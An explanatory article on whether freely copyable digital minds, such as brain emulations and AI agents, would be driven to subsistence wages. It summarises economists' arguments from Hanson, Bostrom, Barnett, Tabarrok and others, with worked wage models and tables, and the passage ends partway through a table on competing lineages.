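# Malthusian competition among copyable minds: whether digital workers would end up at bare subsistence

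## What are copyable minds, and what does subsistence mean for them?

A copyable mind is a mind that runs as software, so a working duplicate costs little more than the hardware it runs on. If such minds could do paid work, and people were free to make as many as they could find computers for, their number might grow much faster than the economy that employs them. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that wages would then fall a long way, possibly to subsistence, meaning the bare cost of keeping a worker running. This hypothesis is called Malthusian after Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), the English political economist who thought that population growth kept the working class close to subsistence.

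### Emulations and artificial systems

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) outlines one way to make a copyable mind, starting from a human brain. Technicians would freeze the brain, slice it, and scan the slices at high resolution. Image-processing software would turn the scans into a three-dimensional map of the neurons, the synapses that connect them, and the strength of each connection. A large enough computer would then simulate the mapped network, using a mathematical model of how each kind of component behaves. The result is an emulation, which some writers call an upload or an "em".

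Hanson compares emulating a brain to porting a program to a new machine. A programmer can port software without understanding how it works, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Likewise, the builders of an emulation would need a good enough model of a synapse or a nerve cell, but hardly any theory of how a brain produces a thought. But Hanson expected that an emulation whose model was slightly wrong, for example about how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad.

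Nobody has emulated a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a technical roadmap, and Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, took its estimates to mean that emulation might be feasible by the middle of this century. AI researchers have disagreed about which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. In a survey reported in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of online seminar notes, 46 percent of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence chose whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from the hundred most cited authors in AI did.

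The other route is an artificial system, which engineers design or train without copying any particular brain. An emulation would begin with one person's memories, job skills, attachments and wish to go on living. An artificial mind might have none of these and could be quite alien. This difference affects what wage a mind would accept and whether its life would be good or bad for it. It matters less for copying, since both kinds are files. Shulman applied his argument to both. His Oxford seminar of January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, dealt with intelligent software in general, and his paper of the same year dealt with emulations. Here, "digital worker" means any copyable mind, emulated or artificial, that does paid work.

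### Malthus's mechanism

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus argued that an unchecked population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8) while its food supply grows only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4). Modern economists reach his conclusion from weaker premises. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) uses only two: higher incomes make the population grow faster, and production depends on a fixed factor, an input that investment cannot multiply. In a farming society, the fixed factor is land.

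Suppose a better plough raises the harvest. Families now earn more than they need to live and replace themselves, so they raise more children. When those children grow up, they crowd the existing fields or farm poorer soil, so each produces less than their parents did. Income per head falls and families have fewer children, until income is back at its old level and the population, now larger, stops growing.

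In Ashraf and Galor's model, output per worker is y = (AX/L)^α, where X is the amount of land, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers, and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much production depends on land. Adults spend a share γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ to raise, so an adult has n = γy/ρ children. For simplicity, each child has one parent, so the population is constant when n = 1, which happens at an income of ρ/γ. This level does not depend on technology, so better technology can raise income for a while, but income eventually returns to ρ/γ.

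To illustrate how income returns to its resting level, suppose α is one half, a child costs 5 units, and adults spend a quarter of their income on children, so the resting income is 20. A thousand workers each earn that income when an invention doubles A.

| Generation | Workers | Income per worker | Children per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 1,000 | 20.0 | 1.00 |
| First | 1,000 | 28.3 | 1.41 |
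| Second | 1,414 | 23.8 | 1.19 |
| Third | 1,682 | 21.8 | 1.09 |
| Fourth | 1,834 | 20.9 | 1.04 |
| In the long run | 2,000 | 20.0 | 1.00 |

The resting income in this model can be above starvation level. If adults spent only an eighth of their earnings on children, it would be 40. The resting income depends on how much people want to reproduce as well as on what it costs to stay alive, and this will also matter for copies.

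The historical record fits the mechanism fairly well. Ashraf and Galor compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500, using an early start to farming as a proxy for better technology. Places with better technology or land were more densely populated but not detectably richer. Income figures for those dates are reconstructions, and failing to detect an effect does not prove there was none. Still, the estimated effects on income were only about a tenth as large as those on density.

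Our World in Data's *Breaking out of the Malthusian trap* (2020) describes the trap in England. In the three years after the plague arrived in 1348, the population fell from 4.8 million to 2.6 million. By the end of the century average income had risen by almost 50 percent, because the survivors could abandon the worst land. Between 1450 and 1650 the economy more than doubled, but the population grew at the same rate, so the average person was no better off.

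### Why industrial countries escaped

Malthus published while England was leaving this regime. Our World in Data dates the escape to about 1685, when English population and income per person began to rise together. Average income has since grown 24-fold. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) puts the start of productivity growth earlier, at 1600, and estimates it at only 2 percent per decade until 1800.

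Such slow productivity growth could raise wages because population responded so slowly to higher incomes. On the same estimates, doubling real incomes in pre-industrial England added only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade to population growth, and the population took more than a century to recover half of its losses from a plague. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that wages could stay well above their long-run level for centuries, provided productivity kept rising slowly. Steam power then replaced land with coal as the source of energy. This made land less important to production, so an extra worker lowered wages less.

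Biology limits how fast people can multiply. A couple can have about one child a year, as Bostrom points out, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Most couples now have far fewer children than they could. *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that world fertility has dropped from almost five children per woman in 1950 to 2.2. In August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded that fertility had probably fallen below the replacement level, the rate that keeps the population stable, for the first time that year, according to the news report *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. Families became smaller over this period as the world became richer, which is the opposite of the response Malthus's mechanism requires.

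### Which of these brakes copying removes

Copying removes the biological limit on population growth. It takes about 25 years to produce a human lawyer, but a copy of a software lawyer knows the law as soon as it starts running and can itself be copied. Bostrom thought that a population of uploads could double in days or less. Even at one doubling a month, a single mind would have 4,096 running instances after a year, whereas an economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double.

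The preference for small families also limits population growth much less, because parents no longer make the decision. Parents seldom recover the money they spend on a child. A copy can earn from its first day, so whoever pays for it, whether the mind itself, an employer or an investor, may recover the cost. Hanson imagines an upload who practises contract law and has no particular wish for company. Someone offers to pay for a duplicate of her, and she might well agree if she thinks the duplicate's life would be worth living. If wages are high enough, she might agree even though the duplicate starts out in debt for its own hardware. The population would still grow if most uploads refused such offers, as long as a few accepted.

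Growth in output can still slow the fall towards subsistence, but it now has to keep pace with a population that can grow far faster. Bostrom concludes that the economy could not keep up with freely reproducing uploads, and that a welfare programme guaranteeing each of them a minimum income would soon go bankrupt.

He also thought that the change could come almost instantaneously, but each running copy occupies a machine. Once the spare computers are full, the population can grow only as fast as factories make more. Hanson had this limit in mind when he wrote that the remaining checks on reproduction would be economic and political. The speed of the change therefore depends on how fast an economy can build hardware, which could be very fast by the standards of human generations but still requires mines, power stations and construction sites.

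### Subsistence as a running cost

Programs don't need food, so "subsistence" needs a different definition for them. A copy's running cost is the hourly cost of hardware rental, power, cooling, bandwidth and upkeep. Subsistence is an income that just covers the running cost and leaves nothing for leisure, saving or further copies. Shulman uses the word similarly, equating emulation subsistence with rented hardware, bandwidth and the like.

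Hanson considers a population to be at the subsistence limit when a lower standard of living would reduce the workers' output so much that they could not afford even that lower standard. If an emulation does poor work without rest or friends, then some rest and some friends are part of its upkeep, just as cooling is.

This floor could be far below the human one. A person at subsistence has to buy food and shelter and, in Malthus's model, raise a replacement. In an extreme case Hanson worked out, an upload has a humanlike body about 7 millimetres tall, thinks and moves about 260 times faster than a person, and draws about 16 watts. In a day it would use about 0.4 kilowatt-hours and live through 260 days of experience. A human eating 2,000 kilocalories a day would take in about 600 kilowatt-hours of food energy over 260 days, roughly 1,500 times as much.

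These figures assume nanomechanical computers, which no one has built, and a brain that runs at 10^15 instructions per second, so they show what might be possible rather than what early emulations would cost. The first emulations could easily cost more to run than a human worker earns, in which case nobody would use them for ordinary jobs. But hardware prices tend to fall, which lowers the running cost, while a human body keeps needing about the same amount of food. If hardware prices fall far enough, a wage that fully maintains a copy will be too low to feed a person. The wage model is needed to explain why free copying might push pay down to that level.

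An income at this floor also doesn't imply hunger or squalor. Humans who can't afford food feel hungry because their bodies need it, but the software for a mind in a simulated setting can leave hunger out. Karnofsky writes in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that digital people could live without disease, violence or debilitating pain, and that their only remaining material need would be the computing resources to run. Pleasant surroundings might cost little compared with running the mind that enjoys them, although Hanson adds the condition that the simulation must not be too expensive.

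Poverty would take other forms for copyable minds. A copy that fell behind on its rent might run more slowly, or stop. Hanson writes of copies that run out of money and face eviction from their own brains and bodies. A copy at exact subsistence could not afford any free time, even if its simulated surroundings were pleasant. Those surroundings would also depend on who controls the software. Karnofsky stresses that the owner of a virtual environment could have almost unlimited power over the people in it. Whether such lives would be good is a separate question from how much they cost to run.

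### Where the idea comes from

Hanson published his essay in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994, drawing on a 1990 economics paper by Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart, "Malthusian Selection of Preferences". Bostrom addressed the theme in a 2004 philosophical essay on where unguided evolution might lead. Shulman followed in 2010 with his short paper on groups of emulations whose members accept their own deletion. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of a society of emulations, later brought the subject to a wider audience.

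## Why would free copying push wages down to the cost of running a copy?

The argument starts with a contract lawyer deciding whether to be copied. In Hanson's version, the original keeps her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy starts without them. She agrees if the copy's wages, plus interest on any savings it begins with, would cover the lowest standard of living she thinks worth having.

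If contract lawyers earn well above that minimum, even a copy that starts in debt can reach it. The copy has the same skills and outlook as the original, so it would probably accept a similar offer. Copying can therefore continue until the wage falls to the lawyer's minimum. That minimum would be lower for a lawyer who enjoys the company of copies and higher for one who resents the competition.

### Why a few willing lawyers are enough

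Suppose 997 out of 1,000 contract lawyers always refuse to be copied, and the other three agree to it for any job that pays at least 20 dollars an hour. A copy of one of those three can then fill any job that pays more. If their copies double in number every month, the copies will outnumber the original thousand lawyers within nine months. The 997 refusals only affect who the new lawyers are, and do not hold the wage up.

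Hanson concluded that wages across the trade would quickly fall to near the lowest that any one such upload will accept. A large fraction of working lawyers would then be copies of that one person. Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs, even though the trade would employ more lawyers than before. He assumed a few willing uploads, enough that they could not conspire to keep their wages high.

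The lowest wage the lawyer will accept may still be well above her running cost. The wage then falls further only if someone else will work for less, which is more likely if people who accept low wages are copied more. With an artificial system, an owner may decide whether to run another copy, and gains by doing so whenever the copy earns more than it costs to run. The wage can then fall to the running cost without the copies agreeing to it.

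Hanson expected uploads to push down wages sooner in some trades than in others. Copies of one person think alike, which is a drawback in creative work but may be an advantage in contract law, where a large group of standardised workers can build a shared reputation. Early uploads would also lack good bodies, so he thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. Even a trade with no trained uploads is not permanently safe, because a copy can borrow the money to learn it if the pay is high enough.

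### What the wage has to cover

Hanson later put the resting point of wages into a formula. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview about emulations, he said that the wage for each type of job must fall to the sum of three costs:

wage = hardware + (training ÷ number of trained copies) + margin

The hardware term is the cost of renting and running a computer for one copy. The training term becomes small when many copies share it. Suppose it costs 400,000 dollars to train a lawyer, and each copy then works for 20,000 hours. A single copy would have to earn 20 dollars an hour to pay for the training. With 10,000 copies, each would have to earn only a fifth of a cent an hour towards training. In a rare speciality with work for just ten copies, each would still have to earn 2 dollars an hour towards it.

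Wages would exceed the hardware cost by whatever margin it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the same type of job. A second emulation won't pay to train as a lawyer if she expects competition to push the wage down to the hardware cost, because she would never recover her money. Hanson compared this to software, which often sells for much more than the cost of one more copy because the seller has to recoup the cost of writing it.

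It is unclear how far above subsistence Hanson thought wages would be. In a 2016 review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor asks whether the book means 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent, and reads him as hinting at 50. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, recalls a figure of about double the hardware cost and objects that competition would remove the excess. If hardware costs 2 dollars an hour, these estimates put the wage between 2 and 4 dollars. The margin would matter a great deal to the copies, since it is all they would have for leisure or saving, but much less to a human lawyer used to earning 100 dollars an hour.

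The formula includes no premium for talent. *The Age of Em* explains, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on the economics website Econlib, that the most skilled emulation can be as plentiful as any other. Pay would still vary with the cost of training, but most of the premium for being clever or healthy would disappear. Employers would then hire more lawyers relative to janitors than they do now, because the pay gap between them would be smaller.

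Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, applies similar reasoning to present-day AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. It is tempting to think that agents will push wages to zero because they cost almost nothing to copy. Zhu replies that every hour of an agent's work takes up scarce hardware, so the hardware market sets the limit. On a task that agents can do as well as people, the human wage can be at most

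λ × k × r

where r is the hourly rent for one unit of hardware, k is the number of units needed for an hour of agent work, and λ is the number of agent-hours that equal one human hour. Zhu puts the rent of one high-end processor at 2 dollars an hour. If an agent needs one processor and works as well as a person, the ceiling is 2 dollars. A person who is twice as productive as the agent could earn 4 dollars. If a small model that uses a twentieth of a processor is good enough, the ceiling for an equally productive person is 10 cents.

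Zhu offers these numbers as an illustration based on prices in 2024 and 2025, not as an estimate for real jobs. The ceiling also applies only to the part of a job that agents can take over. In Zhu's example, agents can take over about 80 percent of a junior paralegal's work, such as extracting clauses and writing summaries, but only 30 percent of a senior litigator's, so the paralegal's pay would fall much further.

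### A worked example

These formulas say at what wage copying stops, but not how many copies there will be by then. That depends on how fast the value of extra work declines. Take a trade with 1,000 workers who each earn 100 dollars an hour, and suppose that with N workers the hourly wage is

w = 100 × (N/1,000)^(−1/2)

so that the wage halves whenever the number of workers quadruples. A copy costs 2 dollars an hour to run, and training costs and margins are too small to matter. Anyone can add a copy, and it pays to do so as long as the wage is above 2 dollars. Copying stops when the workforce is (100/2)² = 2,500 times its original size, which is 2.5 million.

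| Workers | Hourly wage | Wage minus running cost | All wages, per hour | Total product, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100.00 | $98.00 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 10,000 | $31.62 | $29.62 | $316,000 | $632,000 |
| 100,000 | $10.00 | $8.00 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $3.16 | $1.16 | $3,160,000 | $6,320,000 |
| 2,500,000 | $2.00 | $0.00 | $5,000,000 | $10,000,000 |

The wage has fallen by 98 percent, while the total wage bill has risen fifty-fold, from 100,000 to 5 million dollars an hour.

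Nobody in this trade gains by making fewer copies. When there are 10,000 workers, one more copy earns 29.62 dollars an hour above its running cost and lowers every other worker's wage by about a sixth of a cent. Together the workers lose about 16 dollars an hour, but whoever makes the copy bears almost none of that loss. A single family that controlled every copy would bear all of it, and would do best to stop at 625,000 copies, where the wage is 4 dollars an hour. Hanson's argument therefore needs several willing uploads who cannot agree to limit their numbers.

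The last column includes income that does not go to workers. Employers pay every worker what the last one hired adds to output. Earlier workers added more, because each had more of the fixed factor to work with. All the workers' contributions add up to exactly twice the wage bill. The other half of output goes to the owners of the fixed factor, whose income also rises from 100,000 to 5 million dollars an hour.

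At a wage of 2 dollars, the copies pay their entire half, 5 million dollars an hour, to the companies that supply their hardware, power and upkeep.

Cheaper hardware would make the copies better off only briefly. If the running cost halves to 1 dollar an hour, each copy earns a surplus of 1 dollar an hour, and copying starts again. It stops when there are 10 million copies and the wage is 1 dollar. Total product is then 20 million dollars an hour, again split equally between wages and the owners of the fixed factor.

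The final number of workers depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which employers increase hiring when the wage falls by 1 percent. The example assumes an elasticity of 2. If it were 1, copying would stop at 50,000 workers and the wage bill would stay at 100,000 dollars an hour. If it were one half, copying would stop at about 7,070 workers and the wage bill would fall to about 14,100 dollars an hour.

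The wage ends at 2 dollars in all three cases. The elasticity only changes how many copies share the work and whether labour as a whole earns more or less than before. Zhu makes the same distinction for agents, where the ceiling limits the wage but total pay could still rise if cheap cognitive work creates enough new demand.

An elasticity of 2 is plausible if employers find many new uses for cheap labour. Hanson expected them to replace some computers and other productivity aids with workers once wages were low enough. Companies might also pay for legal checks that nobody would buy at 100 dollars an hour. But it is hard to know how many such uses they would find, because the wage in the example falls fifty-fold, much further than wages in most labour markets have ever moved.

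### From one trade to the whole economy

Hanson defended the general claim in a podcast with the economist Russ Roberts. In his account of the discussion, *Roberts On Robots* on Overcoming Bias, he imagined trillions of immigrants waiting offshore, willing to work for a dollar an hour. He argued that wages would fall to a dollar an hour if a country let in everyone who wanted to come. Roberts objected that some workers would earn more because their skills complement those of the newcomers. Cheap contract lawyers, for example, might create more work for judges, but this protects judges only as long as copies cannot do their job too.

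The argument is also harder to apply to the whole economy than to a single trade. As one trade adds workers, the extra work is worth less and less because the rest of the economy stays about the same size. But an economy that adds workers everywhere can also build more factories and tools for them to use. If it could double everything that production needs, output would also double, and output per worker would stay the same.

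In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell concluded that, unless technology improves some kinds of capital more than others, wages reliably fall only if machines are almost perfect substitutes for people and returns to scale are decreasing. Decreasing returns mean that doubling both workers and equipment less than doubles output. A factor in fixed supply, such as land, causes them.

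Equipment that takes a long time to build can have a similar effect for a while. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives the example of the American railway network, which would be extremely hard to double. If digital workers multiply much faster than railways and other traditional capital, each worker has less capital to work with, and wages fall.

### Hanson's growth model

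Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what happens when the rest of the economy can grow too. He took a standard model of economic growth and changed it just enough to include machines that can do a person's job. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. They add up to less than one, so the model has decreasing returns.

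Labour is the sum of human workers and machine workers, L = H + U, so one machine worker replaces exactly one human. Ordinary computers make workers more productive, while machine workers compete with humans. Both kinds of machine have the same price, P, which falls over time.

Investors then tie the wage to this price. Someone who buys a machine worker gives up the interest that the money could have earned, and also loses money as newer machines get cheaper. The machine has to earn enough to cover both, so the wage must be

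w = (i + d) × P

where i is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. If machine workers earned more than this, investors would buy more of them, and the extra labour would bring the wage down. If they earned less, investors would put their money elsewhere.

Suppose a machine worker costs 10,000 dollars, the interest rate is 5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35 percent a year. The yearly wage settles near 4,000 dollars. Two years later the machine costs 5,000 dollars and the wage is about 2,000. The wage exactly covers the cost of holding the hardware, so it is a subsistence wage as defined earlier, except that the model leaves out power and upkeep.

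Nobody buys machines to use as workers while they cost more than they would earn. The wage is then αY/H, which rises with output per person. Hanson could therefore explain why machines have mostly raised wages so far and still predict that they would lower wages later.

To estimate the effect on growth, he set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, that general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and that computer prices halve every two years. Before machines replace workers, the growth rate in percent is

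(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3

After they do, the supply of labour no longer depends on human births. Labour behaves like another kind of computer, so its exponent of 0.25 moves over to join the 0.02:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45

| | Before machines replace workers | After machines replace workers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
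| Output doubles every | 16 years | 18 months |
| Wages | rise by 2.8% a year | halve every two years |
| Number of workers | grows by 1.5% a year | doubles about every ten months |

After ten years of the faster growth, which would exceed that of any economy on record, output would be about 90 times as large. The number of workers would be about 2,900 times as large, so the wage would be 1/32 of what it was.

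Both results depend heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, the same equation would give growth of about 25 percent a year. If prices stopped falling, growth would drop back to about 4.3 percent and wages would stop falling. Wages keep falling in this model because hardware keeps getting cheaper, and free copying makes wages follow the hardware price down.

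Hanson also tried versions of the model with fewer sudden changes. In one, people's advantage over computers varies by job, and computers first take over the jobs that are easiest for them. Human wages rise as long as people keep a good share of the jobs and output grows faster than the human population. If the human advantage is limited even in the jobs that are hardest for computers, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices.

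The takeover could still be quick. In Hanson's example, the human advantage is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way up the scale as in a job one quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years. In that time, computer prices fall to a quarter of their old level while the remaining human workers' advantage triples, so human wages fall by only about a quarter before falling more steeply later.

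In another version, only humans do some jobs, because customers want a real person to serve them. If those jobs keep a constant share of output, human wages rise with the economy even after machines have taken over all the other jobs. With a human exponent of 0.05 in place of 0.25, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

All versions assume free entry, meaning that investors can add as many machine workers as is profitable. In the simplest one, a machine worker is a perfect substitute for a human. New machines appear instantly and never wear out, whereas real ones need factories and power stations, which take years to build. The interest rate stays constant, even though output grows ten times faster than before. Hanson called his estimates conservative because he let technology improve at a fixed rate and assumed strong decreasing returns. Those assumptions may be conservative,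 but instant production makes the transition look faster than it could be.

The manuscript is undated. Hanson (1998) announced the analysis to a mailing list on 30 September 1998, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. On 5 October, he thanked Doug Bailey, a reader who had suggested a model in which technical progress depends on the economy itself. The surviving version includes such a model and thanks Bailey, so it was probably written after their exchange. This is consistent with *The Economics of Science Fiction*, where Hanson dates the paper to October 1998. His list of working papers gives "Aug.? '98", which may be a guess or refer to an earlier draft.

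### Who receives the income

Hanson's model determines what an hour of work earns, but not who owns everything else. When a reader on the mailing list took the paper to predict poverty for all, Hanson replied that he had not said that. He said his results were consistent with humans getting all the consumption, and also with humans getting no more per head than the machines.

Hanson told another reader that the wage is also the same whether machine workers are owned or free. An investor can buy a machine worker and keep its earnings, or lend a free one the price of its hardware and collect the repayments. Either way, investors add workers until the return is no better than on other investments.

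The worked example shows how much ownership matters. Suppose the 1,000 original workers are human, and each owns a thousandth of the fixed factor. Before copying, each receives 100 dollars an hour in wages and 100 dollars an hour in rent. After copying, each could earn only 2 dollars an hour by working but would receive 5,000 dollars an hour in rent. The hourly income of a worker who owns nothing would fall from 100 dollars to 2, which may not be enough to live on.

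A fairly small holding of the fixed factor would make up for the lost wages. With a fiftieth of an equal share, a worker would start with 100 dollars in wages and 2 in rent, and end with 2 in wages and 100 in rent. But if the fixed factor is land, renters would also pay more for housing. A reader of Econlib (2011) raised this objection to Caplan's argument that humans would live well off their land, capital and robots. Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who was optimistic about population growth.

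Hanson had given similar advice in 1994, suggesting that people spread their savings over many kinds of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and perhaps sell part of their future wages in exchange for shares in mutual funds. Someone who did this could stop working and still get richer.

His argument assumes that a large part of the uploads' wages goes to repaying their loans. Lenders would need ways to enforce repayment, such as refusing credit to any upload if another copy from its family had deliberately defaulted. He also admits that people might choose not to diversify and later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

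Many people have few assets to diversify. Hanson told io9 that most humans would need assets other than their ability to work in order to survive, and that those without such assets might or might not receive charity. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* similarly argues that, in present-day automation, workers benefit from the machines that replace them only if they own part of those machines. In Zhu's analysis, the gains go to energy producers, the owners of computing infrastructure and the holders of rights to AI models, who need not be the people who own most capital today.

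Humans as a group could still become much richer. If they kept a constant share of output in Hanson's growth model, their average income would be about 78 times as high after ten years of the faster growth. In his earlier essay, he expected their share to shrink because uploads who copied themselves and reinvested would own more of the world's wealth over time. Even if the human share halved every five years, average human income would be about 19 times as high after ten years, while a digital worker's wage would have fallen by 97 percent.

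## What could keep the copies' incomes above subsistence?

Even if copying were legal and unrestricted, the copies' incomes might stay above subsistence if the economy grew faster than their numbers, if technology kept raising the value of their work, if their skills stayed scarce, or if they owned property. People who own land or shares could do well even if copies earned only enough to keep running.

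### Growth against copying

Suppose output doubles every year, much faster than in any economy on record, and the number of copies doubles every month. After a year, output is twice as large but there are 4,096 times as many copies, so output per copy is 1/2,048 of what it was. If wages stay a constant share of output, an hourly wage of $100 falls to $2 in about six months.

Hanson thought that if economic growth kept accelerating, it would soon exceed the fastest rate at which people can have babies. Wealth per person would then have to rise, at least until someone built artificial wombs or until raw materials or new knowledge began to run out. Faster growth might not raise wealth per copy in the same way, because copies can multiply as fast as factories can build computers, and a faster-growing economy can also build computers faster.

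Growth could be explosive, but the machine workers would still earn only what their hardware costs to hold. In one version of Hanson's growth model, technology improves with experience of production. When machines take over about 4 percent of the role of human labour, the doubling time of output drops from 16 years to 13 months. If they take over very slightly more, growth keeps accelerating. If this fast growth raises interest rates, the machine workers' wages and the rent on their hardware both rise.

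A shortage of computers has a similar effect. Suppose there are only enough machines for 10,000 copies in the trade described earlier, where that number of workers would earn 31.62 dollars an hour. Anyone who has the file of a willing lawyer gains by renting a machine at any price below that, so bidding pushes the running cost up towards 31.62 dollars. The machines' owners collect the surplus until factories build enough machines to meet demand. The delay could still help human workers. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), discussing a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, write that wages adjust smoothly to automation if computing resources limit the use of AI.

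Expansion into space would not keep incomes up for long. Bostrom pointed out that even expansion at the speed of light adds resources only polynomially, while copies multiply exponentially. The volume settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, as a reader notes in *Superintelligence 17*, a later session of the online seminar on Bostrom's book. At that rate, the volume grows eightfold between year 100 and year 200, but the next eightfold increase takes 200 years and the one after that takes 400.

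A population that doubled once a century would start growing faster than the sphere after about 430 years. One that doubled every month would do so after about four months, before the settlers had covered a tenth of the distance to the nearest star.

### Technology and the value of work

Over the past two centuries, wages rose because technology and equipment improved faster than the number of workers grew. In Epoch AI's article on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and wages, Matthew Barnett writes that this could continue for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever. He defines AGI as technology that can replace people in every task.

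Barnett adds land to a standard production function:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where A is technology, L is labour, K is equipment, W is land, and the exponents add up to one. Investment can increase L and K but not W. If labour and equipment both grow by a factor of x, the wage is multiplied by x^(−c), so it falls unless A rises enough to make up for it.

A larger population of minds also invents more, so A may rise fast enough to keep wages up as long as technology is far from its physical limits. Barnett argues that this cannot last. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computers might reach their limits much sooner. *The future of growth* quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that computing performance would reach its theoretical limits within 250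 years if it kept doubling every two years.

Once progress slows, more labour and equipment push the wage down, as in a farming society that has run out of new land. The wage stops falling when it only covers the cost of sustaining the cheapest worker. For an AGI, Barnett takes this to be the cost of its energy, which could be far less than a human needs to live on. He imagines computers taking up so much land that people can't buy enough food with their wages. He guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below human subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125.

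How soon land and other fixed factors pull down the wage depends on c, which in a competitive economy is the share of output that goes to their owners. Labour and equipment have to grow 32-fold to halve the wage if c is 20 percent, and about a million-fold if c is 5 percent. Trammell thinks this force is weak at present, because only a small share of output pays for natural resources. With c at 5 percent, and labour and equipment doubling every ten months, technology would have to improve by only about 4 percent a year to hold the wage steady. But the share could rise a lot if resources became scarce and nothing could replace them.

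Tabarrok (2025) had already argued in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that human work would keep some value, and he replied to Barnett in a sequel, *What about the horses*. He objects that Barnett treats AI systems and people as perfect substitutes, which would require an AI that does the work of ten programmers to also do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. If it can replace 1,000 programmers but only two economists, people can specialise in economics and produce more than before. Tabarrok concedes that the price of what they produce might fall by more than their output rises. But he expects better tools to make people more productive, which did not happen for horses, and AI owners to spend much of their new income on services from other people.

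A reader of the sequel answered that it takes about 20 years and 300,000 dollars to produce a human worker, but about 20 minutes to start another AI. Arguments from specialisation usually assume a fixed number of workers, but if another AI costs less than a person's food, an employer can use one even for tasks it does only slightly better than the person. Barnett adds that specialisation lets both sides gain from trade, but does not guarantee that the human's gain will pay for food.

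Trammell worked out how the effect of full automation on human wages depends on two assumptions.

| Doubling all workers and equipment | Machines replace people perfectly | Machines are good but imperfect replacements |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles output | Wages fall | Wages could rise or fall |
| exactly doubles output | Wages could rise or fall | Wages rise |
| more than doubles output | Wages rise | Wages rise |

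The table assumes that all kinds of equipment improve equally fast. If machines that work alone improve much faster than the tools people use, investors put less money into those tools. Human wages can then fall even when machines are imperfect replacements for people and doubling all inputs doubles output. In a review of the research, Trammell and Korinek also conclude that wages could rise or fall under full automation, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

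This debate is mostly about human wages, and the reasons for optimism largely fail for copies. Tabarrok's argument works because people differ from AI systems and cannot multiply quickly, but two copies of the same lawyer are nearly perfect substitutes for each other. A preference for human service would not help copies either. *Superintelligence 17* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks machines will not replace a doctor who mainly persuades and motivates her patients. But an emulation of that doctor could also persuade and motivate them, unless they insisted on a biological one.

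Even a high wage might leave copies with nothing to spare. Suppose the hardware for one digital worker costs $1 million and never wears out, power is free, and investors want a return of 10 percent a year. Competition would then bring the wage to $100,000 a year. A human in the same job could live well on that, but a copy would have to pay all of it to the owner of its hardware. So some of Trammell's good outcomes for people would still leave copies at subsistence.

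Better technology, then, mainly allows more copies to exist, and Barnett's fixed factors limit their number in the long run.

### Skills that others cannot supply

Copies of one lawyer cannot charge more than one another, but their lineage (all the copies descended from one original) might be able to charge more than its rivals. Hanson suggested that a lineage might protect the margin that pays for training by making all copying decisions centrally, so that individual copies are not free to duplicate themselves. He thought other lineages might manage with informal agreements.

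In the earlier example, a copy costs 2 dollars an hour to run and demand has an elasticity of 2. A single lineage then does best with a wage of 4 dollars. If n equal lineages each decide how many copies to run, taking the others' numbers as given, the hourly wage is

w = 2 ÷ (1 − 1/(2n))

| Competing lineages | Hourly wage | Copies at work | Surplus of each lineage, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | 625,000 | $1,250,000 |
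| 2 | $2.67 | 1,406,000 | $469,000 |
| 5 | $2.22 | 2,025,000 | $90,000 |
| 10 | $2.11 | 2,256,000 | $24,000 |

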